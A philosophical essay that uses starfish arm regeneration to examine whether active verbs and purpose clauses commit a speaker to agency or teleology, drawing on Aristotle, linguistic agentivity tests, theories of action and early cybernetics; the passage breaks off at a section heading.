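# Does saying that a system does something make it an agent?

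## The question and the concepts it needs

Many starfish can regrow a lost arm. People who describe this, including biologists, use active verbs (the starfish *grows* a new arm) and often say what the growth is for (*in order to* be whole again). Similar wording appears throughout biology, medicine and engineering, and philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have disagreed about how much it commits a speaker to. It might commit the speaker to agency, meaning that the starfish acts and doesn't merely undergo a change. It might also commit the speaker to teleology, which is explanation by ends, goals or purposes. The restored body would then help to explain the growth that leads up to it.

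### How an arm grows back

Ben Khadra, Ferrario and colleagues (2015), in *Re-growth, morphogenesis, and differentiation during starfish arm regeneration*, followed the process in *Echinaster sepositus*, a red Mediterranean starfish. They cut the outer third off one arm of each animal with a scalpel and examined four to six animals at each of five times, the last sixteen weeks after the cut. Within 72 hours, new skin had closed over the wound, covering a swollen patch of scavenging cells, fresh collagen and muscle cells losing their specialised form. At one week, cells of several kinds appeared to be moving into this patch from the body wall, the nervous system and the tube feet (the small hydraulic feet a starfish walks on), and the first specks of new skeleton were visible. At three weeks, the new growth was a stub 1.2 mm long. At ten weeks, it was 1.7 mm long and, by the researchers' count,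 had small versions of all the missing parts. At sixteen weeks, it was a miniature arm 3 mm long, although the digestive glands had still not grown into it. Full replacement takes two or three years in captivity, according to the researchers' own experience; they did not measure this in the study.

The new tissue comes largely from existing tissue. In a companion paper, *Wound repair during arm regeneration in the red starfish Echinaster sepositus* (2015), the same group looked for a blastema, the localised mass of unspecialised, dividing cells from which some animals rebuild a limb. They found no true blastema, and existing tissues rearranged themselves instead. Cell division still plays a part. *Beyond Adult Stem Cells*, a review of regeneration in starfish and other invertebrates, describes intense division at the tip of the regrowing arm. *Tissue Extract Fractions from Starfish Undergoing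 Regeneration Promote Wound Healing* reports that in another species, *Archaster typicus*, skin cells beside the wound multiply and move across it to seal it, and that a half-centimetre tip had largely regrown after 53 days.

The outermost tube foot, at what will be the tip of the arm, develops early. More tube feet, muscles and skeletal plates then form between the tip and the stump. Ben Khadra and colleagues consider this order consistent with a general model of regeneration in which the far end forms first and, by interacting with the stump, sets the positions of everything between, though they want further experiments to confirm it. They also point to earlier work showing that regrowth depends on substances released by the nervous system.

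*Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell 2018), a chapter E. S. Russell first published in 1945, treats stopping at the normal structure as typical of regeneration, but the evidence from starfish is a little less clear. In *Position of arm loss and rate of arm regeneration by Luidia clathrata*, Lawrence and Pomory (2008) cut three arms on each of six animals, one near the central disc, one halfway along and one near the tip. Buds appeared on all the stumps after about eight days. After 54 days the arms had regrown by about 11, 7.7 and 4 mm respectively, so the arm with the most missing grew fastest. Other studies of the species had found that growth slows as an arm nears its final length, in both intact and regrowing arms. *Arm stumps and regeneration models in Asteroidea (Echinodermata)* (Hotchkiss 2009) argues from models of regeneration that in many starfish the growth has no fixed end,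 because the gap between the tip plate and the newest section of the arm never closes. It also describes two stumps that healed and grew nothing back. It is therefore safer to say that regrowth, when it happens, slows towards the length of a normal arm than to say that it stops when the form is restored. This makes it less obvious which form someone means when they say that the restored form is what the growth is *for*.

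### Four things one might say

The account above hardly presents the starfish as doing anything, though it does say that cells move and nerves release substances. The biologists themselves sometimes describe the whole animal as acting. Ben Khadra and colleagues write that starfish which have lost an arm "apparently allocate energy to the process of arm regeneration" and not to feeding. "Allocate" would describe a decision if the subject were a finance minister, but here it may describe only where the energy goes.

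The descriptions on offer rise in strength:

1. A new arm is forming.
2. The starfish is growing a new arm.
3. The starfish is growing a new arm in order to restore its form.
4. The starfish is acting for a purpose of its own.

Everyone agrees that a new arm is forming, but they disagree about what each of the stronger statements commits the speaker to. One person might hold that a statement implies agency as soon as the starfish is the subject of an active verb. Another might accept the verb but object to "in order to", arguing that only a creature with a mind can do one thing for the sake of another. A third might accept both and object only to "of its own". A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating in order to keep a room warm, but the purpose seems to belong to the householder.

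Agency and purpose can also occur separately. Hearts beat in order to move the blood, and a physiologist can say so without regarding hearts as agents in any rich sense. A man drumming his fingers on a table is doing something, perhaps for no purpose. So the claims that something is an agent and that there is a purpose need separate support, even when one sentence seems to make both.

### What a sentence entails and what it suggests

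A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. "Three arms are damaged" entails that at least two are. A sentence suggests whatever hearers infer from it that the speaker can deny without contradicting herself. "Some of the arms are damaged" suggests that the others are sound, but the speaker can add "in fact all of them are." Strictly, a speaker is committed only to what her sentence entails, although what it suggests can mislead just as badly.

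We can test whether a sentence entails something or only suggests it by adding a denial and checking for a contradiction. "The starfish is growing a new arm, but no new arm is forming" is a contradiction. "The starfish is growing a new arm, but it has no idea that it is" sounds fine, so the active verb at most suggests awareness. The test is less clear when the sentence includes a purpose clause, as in "The starfish is growing a new arm in order to restore its form, but it does not want anything." Some hearers accept this, while others feel that the speaker has withdrawn half of what she said.

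The philosopher Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), sides with those who accept it. Phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" are teleological, he says, because they express a relation between means and end, as when a biologist explains that a bee wiggles in order to direct the rest of the hive to pollen. But he takes it that scientists who offer such explanations are not implying that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. (A goal-directed system, roughly, is one that tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbance; whether that takes a mind is a further matter.)

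Russell's explanation for why the mental picture comes so readily is that the vocabulary is too small. He thought that an organism strives towards its normal completion, mostly without consciousness or foresight of the end. In his view, the only words for this are ones like "effort", "perseverance" and "urge", which apply first to people and so make the striving sound too human. On this account, a hearer who imagines a determined little starfish is responding to the English words, not to a fact about starfish. Russell still believed that the striving was real and went to the core of what an organism is, so he does not support those who want to explain the purposes away.

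The contradiction test also doesn't account for non-literal speech. Taken literally, "The sea is angry" entails that the sea has an emotion, but a speaker can say it without believing that, because she doesn't mean it literally. Similarly, a biologist could think that "in order to" entails a purpose and still use it of starfish as a figure of speech or a convenient shorthand. Two people who argue about the starfish may therefore agree about the animal and about what the words mean, and disagree only about whether anyone should mean them literally.

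### Efficient and final causes

The question "Why is the arm growing?" has quite different kinds of answer. In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause. Two of them, the matter a thing consists of and its form, can be set aside here. The efficient cause is what brings a change about, "the primary source of the change or coming to rest", as a father is a cause of his child. The final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens. Aristotle observes that someone who says a man is walking about "to be healthy" thinks he has given the cause. The two kinds need not conflict. Hard work is the efficient cause of fitness, which can in turn be the final cause of hard work.

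For the starfish, the efficient causes include the cut, the substances from the nerves, and the movement and division of cells. The restored form would be the final cause if we used it to explain the process, by saying that the cells move and divide *because* doing so leads to a whole starfish. Saying only that the process ends in a whole starfish describes its outcome without giving a final cause. Rivers regularly end in the sea, but few people would say that they flow in order to reach it.

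Aristotle required an end to be good as well as a regular endpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* presents the final cause as the answer to the question "What is its good?", and cites his remark that not everything that comes last has a claim to be an end, but only what is best. A starfish's life ends in death, but its arm does not grow for the sake of death. The good might be the arm's complete shape, or it might be what a complete set of arms is useful for, such as walking and feeding. The definition does not mention a mind. Aristotle's model was the casting of a bronze statue, in which the mould and the melting are for the sake of the statue. The encyclopedia reads him as intending this explanation to work without any appeal to the craftsman's beliefs and desires.

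Final causes nevertheless came to be viewed with suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists four reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified in 1988. Explanations by ends seem to require a special life force and causes that work backwards in time, and for both reasons they seem to conflict with mechanistic explanation. They also seem to attribute a mind to things that have none.

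The easiest worry to state is about time. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a kidney, which must be part of the body before it can filter blood. How, then, can its filtering explain why it is there, unless the future influences the present? The arm makes the puzzle more striking because the process is so slow. Cells move towards the wound in the first week, but the arm isn't complete for two or three years. If the complete arm explains the movement, it seems to influence something that happened years before it existed.

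Tugby thinks that this objection rests on a misunderstanding, because an explanation by ends does not entail that the end is ever reached. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Likewise, a starfish that a predator eats in the second month was growing an arm, although there never was a complete arm that could have acted on the past. That seems right as far as it goes, since "in order to restore its form" should not mean that a future arm moves the cells. But if the complete arm never exists, something about the starfish during the growth has to make a complete arm its end, rather than the two-millimetre stub it had reached, and the reply leaves open what that is. Tugby himself grants that unfulfilled ends raise difficult questions about what it means to be directed at a goal.

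A knife is for cutting because somebody made it for that. The other main reason for suspicion is that talk of ends in nature can likewise sound like talk of a designer. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman shapes the world and its living things after an external model. Aristotle placed the end of an organism's development within the organism, and Kant later argued that human beings cannot help understanding living things in terms of purposes. The designer's best-known advocate in Britain was William Paley, whose *Natural Theology* (1802) explained the fitness of animals for their lives by a benevolent Creator. Darwin's theory of natural selection explained the same fitness without a Creator. His contemporaries already disagreed about whether he had removed purposes from biology or made them respectable, and he himself used the phrase "final causes" in his notebooks. The older story that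 Descartes and his contemporaries had already removed final causes from science may also be exaggerated, as some historians cited by Tugby think.

The objection from time and the objection from design need different answers. A divine craftsman would answer the objection from time, because his plan would exist before the arm did, and this is part of why the idea of a designer was attractive. But a designer would not by himself make the starfish an agent, because the purpose of regrowing arms would belong first to him, as a thermostat's purpose belongs first to its builder. Showing that the starfish had a purpose of its own would take a further argument.

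### Four concepts of an agent

The word "agent", like "cause", has several meanings. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent used in different disciplines, which he calls intentional, rational, intelligent and minimal. Whether a starfish is an agent depends on which concept is meant. It also helps to distinguish an animal from the processes in its body. A person is an agent on any account, but the healing of a graze on her knee is not one of her actions in the sense that interests philosophers of action.

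Intentional agency is the most demanding kind. An intentional agent acts because of its own beliefs, desires or intentions. Aristotle's walker is one if he walks because he wants to be healthy and believes that walking helps. The regrowth of a starfish's arm clearly fails this test, because beliefs about arms play no part in explaining why the cells divide. Some researchers confine intentional agency to humans, and others find it widely among vertebrates. Neither view extends it to the starfish itself, which is an invertebrate.

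Economists have a thinner notion, the rational agent, whose choices maximise its utility. The term describes the pattern of an agent's choices, not its psychology. Suppose an animal takes food A over food B, and B over C. If it also takes A over C, and its other choices are similarly consistent, it behaves as if it were maximising something. Researchers have tested this in rats, pigeons and insects. To find out whether a starfish is a rational agent, one would have to offer it options and record what it takes. Watching it regrow an arm would not help, because nothing in that process looks much like a choice.

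An intelligent agent, in the sense common in artificial intelligence, is anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat qualifies, and so does the starfish. When turned on its back, it works to right itself, and Russell reports that it stops trying if given an object to cling to. It is less clear whether regrowing an arm exercises the same capacity. The rate of growth varies with how much of the arm is missing, which looks like a response to something. But Lawrence and Pomory found different rates in arms of the same animal, and concluded that the control was probably local rather than exerted by the whole body. On that reading, the stump might be what responds. The concept gives no reason to prefer the whole animal, since Okasha also counts cells, and systems such as the immune system, as intelligent agents.

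That leaves minimal agency, which means doing something rather than having something happen to one. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, Okasha counts a change as something a system does if the proximate cause, the last step before the change, lies inside the system. In this sense, a beating heart and a swimming bacterium are both agents. The starfish regrowing its arm is also an agent, because the cells that move and the nerves that supply them are its own, even though the scalpel came from outside. Losing the arm to the scalpel was something that happened to the starfish. But starfish can also shed an arm by themselves, which biologists call autotomy, and in that case losing the arm is something the starfish does.

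## What the verb "to do" commits a speaker to

In both "The starfish lost an arm" and "The starfish shed an arm", the verb is active and the starfish is its subject, but only shedding is something the starfish does. So an active sentence doesn't entail agency just because it is active. English has many verbs like "lose". People inherit debts and undergo operations, and nobody takes the grammar to mean that they are acting. If "The starfish is growing a new arm" commits a speaker to agency of some kind, the commitment must come from the meaning of "grow".

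### A test for doing

Linguists have tried to say what separates verbs like "shed" from verbs like "lose". In *Some thoughts on agentivity*, Cruse (1973) found that they disagreed even about simple cases. For example, Lyons marked the subject of "see" as agentive, while Gruber classed the verb as non-agentive. Lyons and Halliday also took incompatible positions on the prisoners in "John marched the prisoners". Their disagreement is understandable, since the prisoners do the marching but John makes them do it.

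Cruse's test is whether a sentence entails that its subject did something, which we can check by putting the sentence into the frame "What X did was ...". "What the starfish did was shed an arm" sounds fine, but "What the starfish did was lose an arm" sounds odd unless the speaker means that the starfish was careless. A subject can pass the test without having a mind or being alive. The linguist Ježek cites Cruse for the sentence "What the wind did was to blow the tree down", and notes that scholars still disagree about whether agents must be animate and intentional.

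Cruse thought that a subject could pass for any of four reasons. *Agentivity Decomposition*, the documentation of a piece of software that formalises his analysis, lists them with examples. (*Agentivity Decomposition* also notes that later work has replaced this analysis with a more structured one.)

- **Volitive:** the subject exerts its will, as in "John deliberately drifted downstream".
- **Effective:** the subject exerts force because of its position or motion, as in "The bullet smashed the collar-bone".
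- **Initiative:** the subject sets someone else going by a command, as in "The warder marched the prisoners".
- **Agentive:** the subject uses its own body's energy, as in "John ran".

Each can occur without some of the others. John drifts on purpose but lets the river supply the energy, and the bullet has force without will. Kudrnáčová (1998), in *Intentionality of action in body part movements*, cites Cruse on the separation of will from energy and treats it as well known that doing something need not involve the will. A starfish regrowing an arm builds it from its own tissues and with its own energy, so "What the starfish did was grow a new arm" can pass the test without implying that the starfish wanted an arm.

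The test has weaknesses, though. "What the acid did was dissolve the zinc" sounds as good as the sentence about the wind, but it is hard to say which of the four features applies. The acid has no will and commands nobody. It doesn't strike the zinc as a bullet strikes a bone, and it has no body whose energy it could use as a runner does. Either one of the features has to be defined more broadly or the list is incomplete.

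The frame "what he did was" can also suggest an intention. "He grew a beard" leaves open whether he meant to, but "What he did was grow a beard" sounds like an answer to "How did he avoid the police?" A hearer who detects an intention in the second sentence may be responding to the frame and not to the verb "grow".

### How agent-like a subject has to be

David Dowty's 1991 account replaced the yes-or-no question with a count. His aim was to explain why, when a verb has two participants, one of them becomes the subject and the other the object. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty’s ‘Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection’*, sets out his two lists. Five properties make a participant more agent-like:

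- volition
- sentience or perception
- causing an event or a change of state in another participant
- movement relative to another participant
- existing independently of the event

Five other properties make a participant more patient-like, including undergoing a change of state, being affected by another participant, and coming into existence only through the event. The participant with the most agent-like properties becomes the subject, and the one with the most patient-like properties becomes the object.

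A property counts only if the verb guarantees it in all its uses. "Assassinate" guarantees that its subject has all five agent-like properties. "See" guarantees sentience, but not volition or causing anything. The participant with the most of these properties becomes the subject, regardless of which ones they are, so a single property can be enough when the other participants have none.

The verb "grow" commits a speaker to very little. Trees grow leaves, so the verb doesn't imply volition or sentience, and it doesn't require anything to move past anything else. When a starfish grows an arm, the starfish exists independently of the growing and arguably causes a change. The arm exists only because of the growing and changes throughout, and its length measures how far the growing has got. The starfish therefore has at most two agent-like properties and the arm has several patient-like ones,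 so the starfish can be the subject without needing a mind.

Counting two properties for the starfish may be too generous, because the properties overlap. Levin points out that volition presupposes sentience, and that all the others presuppose independent existence. If the starfish must already exist to cause a change, then only the causing counts separately toward its being an agent. Some of the linguists she discusses would go further and reduce several of the properties to control over how the situation unfolds. A starfish might do worse on that version, because it isn't clear that it controls its regrowth the way a driver controls a car.

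Hearers can still read more into a subject than the verb guarantees. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects and objects of ordinary transitive sentences for Dowty's properties, and rated the subjects as more agent-like. The study also used nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg". Someone who reads that is likely to picture the rom doing something to the zarg, without knowing what either of them is. The grammar of "The starfish is growing a new arm" may encourage a similar picture. By the distinction drawn earlier, the sentence would only suggest that picture, and the speaker could still deny it.

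### Growing an arm and growing a beard

"Grow" works with and without an object. We can say "The arm grew" or "The starfish grew an arm", just as we can say "The lectern moved" or "The curate moved the lectern". The philosophers Alvarez and Hyman (1998) use the lectern example in *Agents and their Actions* to show what the object adds. "The curate moved the lectern" implies that the curate caused the lectern to move, while "The lectern moved" does not mention a cause.

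"The gardener grew tomatoes" fits this pattern well, because she planted and watered them, but "He grew a beard" fits it less well. A man in a coma grows a beard, and we can say "He grew a beard, but he never meant to" without contradiction. Even a man who grows one on purpose only has to stop shaving. His intention explains why the beard is still there, but his skin would have produced the hair anyway.

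But "The starfish grew a new arm" does entail that the growth came from the starfish's own body. If a surgeon grafted another animal's arm onto the stump, the starfish would have a new arm but would not have *grown* one. It is a contradiction to say "The starfish grew the arm, but the growth came entirely from outside its body." This entailment comes from the meaning of "grow" with a part of the body as its object, not from the active voice.

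A change that comes from inside the subject may still not be something the subject does. "The patient grew a tumour" also entails an inner source, since a tumour comes from the patient's own cells, but few people would say that growing it was something the patient did.

### Causes inside and outside

Minimal agency rests on a distinction between what a system does and what happens to it, which Dretske illustrated with a captive rat. If the rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food, the movement is something the rat does, because its proximate cause is inside the rat. If a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it, the same movement is something that happens to the rat, because its proximate cause is outside the rat.

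The word "proximate" is needed because almost everything an animal does has some outside causes. The lever and the food were outside the rat, and the scalpel was outside the starfish, but the last causes before the rat's movement and the starfish's growth were inside the animals.

The tumour also has an inner proximate cause, and so does a heart attack brought on by a clot in the patient's own artery. If the criterion is right, both are things the patient does, which sounds wrong. A defender could reply that we have asked about the wrong system, because the tumour's cells do the dividing and the patient is the one it happens to. That seems reasonable, but it means that an inner cause no longer settles that the *whole animal* does something, since the cause may belong to a part. Someone could then say that the cells at the starfish's stump are growing the arm, too, and the animal is merely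 where they do it.

The difference between the regrowing arm and the tumour is presumably that the arm is good for the animal, or that the body as a whole regulates it. Either would be a reason to say that the starfish itself grows the arm. But Dretske's criterion includes neither, so anyone who relies on the difference is asking for more than minimal agency.

### Agents without minds

Alvarez and Hyman accept many more agents than most philosophers do. In their view, an agent is something that makes things happen, and to act is to exercise the power to cause an event. Beavers do this when they build dams, and oxygen does it when it rusts iron. The usage is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded use of "agent" in English is in a treatise on alchemy from 1471, where it meant a force that can act on matter.

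The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" some acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree, but they deny that anything follows about agency. The acid can't choose whether to use its power to dissolve zinc, but it still has that power and uses it. The man who drops the zinc into the acid can choose, and for a reason, which makes him a different kind of agent. Calling the acid an agent does not credit it with intentions or purposes.

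Taylor also thought that inanimate things are only ever passive. Alvarez and Hyman reply that nothing is permanently an agent or a passive object. A boxer is the agent of the punches he lands and passive when he takes one. A starfish can be passive when it is cut and then be the agent of the growth that follows.

When a starfish regrows an arm, does the starfish do it, or do its cells? Alvarez and Hyman ask a similar question about a person who raises her arm. Events in her brain cause the arm to rise, but they doubt that she causes those events, which they attribute to parts of her body. They find it hard to say where the boundary lies between what she causes and what parts of her body cause, and they are unsure on which side muscle contractions fall. Cell division in the starfish's stump looks more like the brain events, because it would be odd to say that the starfish divides its cells.

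It doesn't follow that the starfish fails to grow the arm. A person raises her arm even if parts of her body, and not she herself, cause the events in her brain. Alvarez and Hyman regard the two explanations as complementary, because the events in the brain explain how she is able to raise the arm. Likewise, a biologist who traces regrowth to cells and nerves has explained how the starfish grows an arm, and hasn't shown that something else grew it. This answers the common worry that using an active verb for a system conflicts with explaining its mechanism. But the reply works only if the growth belongs to the whole animal, and the tumour shows that we can't assume this of everything a body's cells produce.

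A reader might object that this counts too many things as agents, since if the acid is an agent, so is the Moon when it raises the tides. Alvarez and Hyman would probably accept that the Moon is an agent, because they hold that there is agency throughout the natural world. In their sense of the word, calling the starfish an agent is true but not very informative, because it doesn't distinguish the starfish from the acid.

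They also use the word "do" inconsistently. At one point they argue that falling is something that happens to a person, not something she does, so "I fell intentionally" can only be short for "I made (or let) myself fall intentionally." A few pages later they call tripping and falling "things we can do" which are not actions. Ordinary English allows both uses, which is a good reason not to base a theory of agency on the verb "to do".

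### Deeds and their descriptions

Donald Davidson took a much stricter view, that an event is somebody's action only if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains this with his example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, and unknowingly alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action. The man didn't alert the burglar intentionally, but he still did it as an agent, because the same movement was intentional when described as flipping the switch.

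For this to apply to the starfish, its regrowth would have to be intentional under some description. Calling it growing an arm, closing a wound, or recovering the ability to feed from that side doesn't make it intentional, because beliefs and desires don't explain the growth, however we describe it. The same is true of the unintended beard.

The criterion has trouble with cases that seem to lie in between. The encyclopedia treats nest-building ants and a hunting cat as acting in a fuller sense than a fire that burns a log, but if ants have no intentions, Davidson's criterion does not distinguish them from the fire. Kudrnáčová reports a dispute between two linguists about people who do things in their sleep. Wierzbicka thought that a sleeper who kicks off a blanket feels hot and dimly wants to be cooler. Bogusławski replied that sleepers and animals do not, properly speaking, want anything.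 If he is right, either the sleeper did not kick off the blanket, or Davidson's condition is too strict for ordinary talk of doing.

Intentions alone are not enough for an action either, as Davidson saw. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Harry Frankfurt's response that the agent has to guide the movement while it is going on. Davidson did not claim to have a full analysis, and he writes in the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that his essay on agency leaves the central request for one unanswered.

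Ordinary literal uses of active verbs also show that they don't entail Davidson's criterion. A chemist who writes "The acid dissolved the zinc" in a report is stating a literal truth. If active verbs like "dissolve" entailed that the subject had intentions, the sentence would be false. Davidson can be right about what makes something an action in the sense that matters for responsibility and reasons, and it can still be literally true that a starfish grows an arm.

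### Five sentences

The table applies each test to the same five sentences. Some of the answers come from the people named, and the rest apply their criteria to cases they may not have considered.

| Sentence | Cruse: does "What X did was ..." fit? | Dowty: which agent-like properties must the subject have? | Dretske: is the proximate cause inside? | Alvarez and Hyman: does the subject cause an event? | Davidson: is it the subject's intentional act under some description? |
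|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starfish grows an arm | Yes | Independent existence; arguably causing a change | Yes | Yes, if the growth belongs to the animal and not only to its parts | No |
| A starfish has its arm bitten off | No | Independent existence | No | No, the predator does | No |
| Acid dissolves zinc | Yes | Independent existence; causing a change | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A species goes extinct | No | At most independent existence | No, according to Okasha | No | No |
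| A thermostat turns on the heating | Yes | Independent existence; causing a change | Yes | Yes | No |

Davidson's column has the same answer in every row. Davidson designed his criterion to separate a person's actions from other events, and it can't distinguish a starfish that grows an arm from one that has an arm bitten off. Anyone who thinks these two cases really differ needs one of the weaker notions to express the difference.

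The acid is a hard case for Dretske because the zinc contributes to the reaction. Zinc atoms give up electrons to hydrogen ions in the acid, so it would be arbitrary to place the cause wholly on one side. The distinction between inner and outer causes works best for things with a clear boundary and a good deal going on inside, such as a starfish, and a puddle of acid has neither feature.

Okasha uses "goes extinct" as an example of a misleading active verb. We say that a species "goes" extinct, but this is only something that happens to it when all its members die. His conclusion seems right, but it is hard to justify by saying that the cause lies outside the species. Suppose the last members die without offspring because they have become infertile. If a species is made up of its members, that cause is inside it. A better reason may be that the extinction consists only of the deaths, so there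 is no further event for the species to bring about.

When a thermostat turns on the heating, the householder who set the dial the night before also turns it on, even though she is asleep at the time. For Davidson, setting the dial and turning on the heating are one action of hers under two descriptions. Alvarez and Hyman would count two actions, because the turning of the dial and the starting of the heating are two events. They also allow that more than one agent can cause a single event, so we can say that the thermostat turned on the heating without denying that the householder did.

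### The turtle that came ashore

The sentences so far don't say what the growing or dissolving was for, and biologists once worried more about statements of purpose than about the verbs. Colin Pittendrigh recalled in 1958 that his fellow biologists were for a while willing to say that a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs", but not that it came ashore *to lay* them. They meant to reject teleology. Pittendrigh thought they had made a mistake about language, because they assumed that describing a mechanism as end-directed implies that final causes are at work in it. He proposed calling such systems "teleonomic" to make clear that the description doesn't imply final causes.

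His diagnosis certainly holds for the sentence with "and". "The turtle came ashore and laid its eggs" reports two events in order. It would be true even if the turtle came ashore to escape a shark and laid its eggs there because it could not wait. A hearer will assume that the turtle came ashore to lay its eggs, but the speaker can deny this without contradiction. The cautious biologists' sentence suggests the purpose without entailing it, which may be why they could go on using it without confusing anyone.

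The sentence with "to", by contrast, entails that the egg-laying helps to explain why the turtle came ashore, so "The turtle came ashore to lay its eggs, but the egg-laying had nothing to do with why it came" is a contradiction. As with the starfish, the sentence does not entail that the turtle laid its eggs, since a dog might have chased it back into the sea.

Whether Pittendrigh was right about this sentence depends on what he meant by a final cause. He wrote of "the efficiency of final causes", and of teleology "as an efficient causal principle". If a final cause is an end that causes what comes before it, then neither sentence implies one, and his colleagues had no reason to worry. But if a final cause is just an end that we offer as an explanation, as it was for Aristotle, then the sentence with "to" does imply one, and the biologists were right to notice a difference between the sentences.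 They were wrong to think that an end could only explain something by working backwards in time.

Some philosophers think that the purpose clause implies a mind as well. One of them, surprisingly, is Dretske. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes his complaint about botanists who explained that a plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske was happy to call the colour change behaviour, but not purposeful behaviour, which he thought required thought to control what the plant does. His evidence was that the plants would change colour whether or not this succeeded in attracting pollinators. (Bauer notes that elsewhere, in writing about what representations are for, Dretske does accept purposes in nature.)

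The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a woman who posts a letter to apologise to her brother has a purpose, even though she would have posted it whether or not it arrived. Dretske could answer that she would not have posted it if she had *thought* it would never arrive, whereas the plant has no thoughts that could stop it. That difference is real, but it supports his conclusion only if we already agree that purposes must be sensitive to thoughts, and the botanists would not agree.

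The contradiction test gives Dretske a little less support than he needs. "She posted the letter to apologise, but the thought of apologising never entered her head" sounds very strange. "The turtle came ashore to lay its eggs, but it had no thought of eggs" is not strange in the same way, and many people would accept it. If the word "to" required a thought, both sentences should sound strange. The natural explanation is that we expect thoughts in the first sentence because its subject is a person.

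Dretske's side can reply that the turtle sentence sounds acceptable because nobody takes it literally. Bauer, who believes that there are purposes in nature, concedes that this reply has some force. We can describe any process with a predictable outcome as being "for" that outcome. If someone said that the Moon's gravity serves the purpose of creating tides, we would all treat it as a metaphor. People who think that a purpose clause is literal only when a mind is involved can easily explain why the Moon doesn't count. Those who want to take the turtle literally and the Moon metaphorically have to find some other difference between the two cases, and it can't be grammatical, because the two sentences have the same structure.

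## Purpose defined by feedback and self-correction

One possible difference between the turtle and the Moon is that the turtle can correct her course. If a wave carries her sideways, she will probably turn back towards the beach, whereas the Moon would follow much the same orbit if the Earth had no seas. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to define purpose by this kind of self-correction. They wanted a definition that would cover both animals and machines and rest only on what an observer can see from outside.

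In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues record an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that changes it. They leave what the object is made of and how its parts fit together to a separate kind of study, which they call functional. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful by itself, so they divide behaviour four times.

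Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for what it does, and *passive* if it doesn't. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it. A starfish regrowing an arm is active, since the energy comes from its own body.

Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise it is random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it moves toward such a condition. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands don't move toward any particular final position. Someone can fire a gun for a purpose or at random, so the purpose is not intrinsic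 to the gun. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they keep the concept of purpose because they think that in voluntary action the purpose is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that end, and the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. This is an odd defence for a paper that sets out to study behaviour from outside, because an observer can see the arm move but not what the person chose.

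Purposeful behaviour is *teleological*, in the paper's special sense, if negative feedback controls it, that is, if the gap between the present state and the goal drives a change that reduces the gap. When the torpedo drifts off course, signals from the target make it turn back. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before any new signal from the frog could alter it. The same is true of a machine that someone has set to strike a lamp but that cannot detect light.

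The paper isn't consistent here, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal only starts a movement like the snake's, whereas it guides a torpedo throughout. This explanation fits the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but the blind machine receives no signal from the lamp. If anyone received one, it was the person who aimed the machine, and in that case the purpose seems to be that person's, as it did with the gun.

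Feedback can also go wrong in a characteristic way. Suppose a machine is 10 degrees off its target and each correction is half the error. The error falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 degrees, and so on towards zero. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings back by 25 degrees and ends up 15 degrees off on the other side. The next errors are 22.5 and 33.75 degrees, on alternate sides, and it never settles on the target. In general, if e is the error and each correction is g times the error, then

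eₙ₊₁ = (1 − g) eₙ,

and the error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 2.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such growing swings, without the numbers, and compare them with what happens to patients who have a damaged cerebellum. A patient at rest has no obvious trouble, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The likeness led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The patient is plainly trying to drink even though he fails, so a definition of purpose must not require success.

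Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it allows for where the goal is going. An amoeba only follows a moving source, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The cat has to predict just the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order prediction. Archery takes prediction of a still higher order. The paper suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

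The regrowing starfish fits only the first division of this scheme well. A complete arm is not a relation to another object or event, so regrowth has no goal in the paper's sense. The animal's attempts to right itself fit the scheme better, because they end with its tube feet against the sea floor. Some machines raise the same problem. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control, whose goal is a set speed, such as 65 miles per hour, and not an object on the road. From here on, a goal can be any state of the system or its surroundings, which covers these cases.

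### What became of final causes

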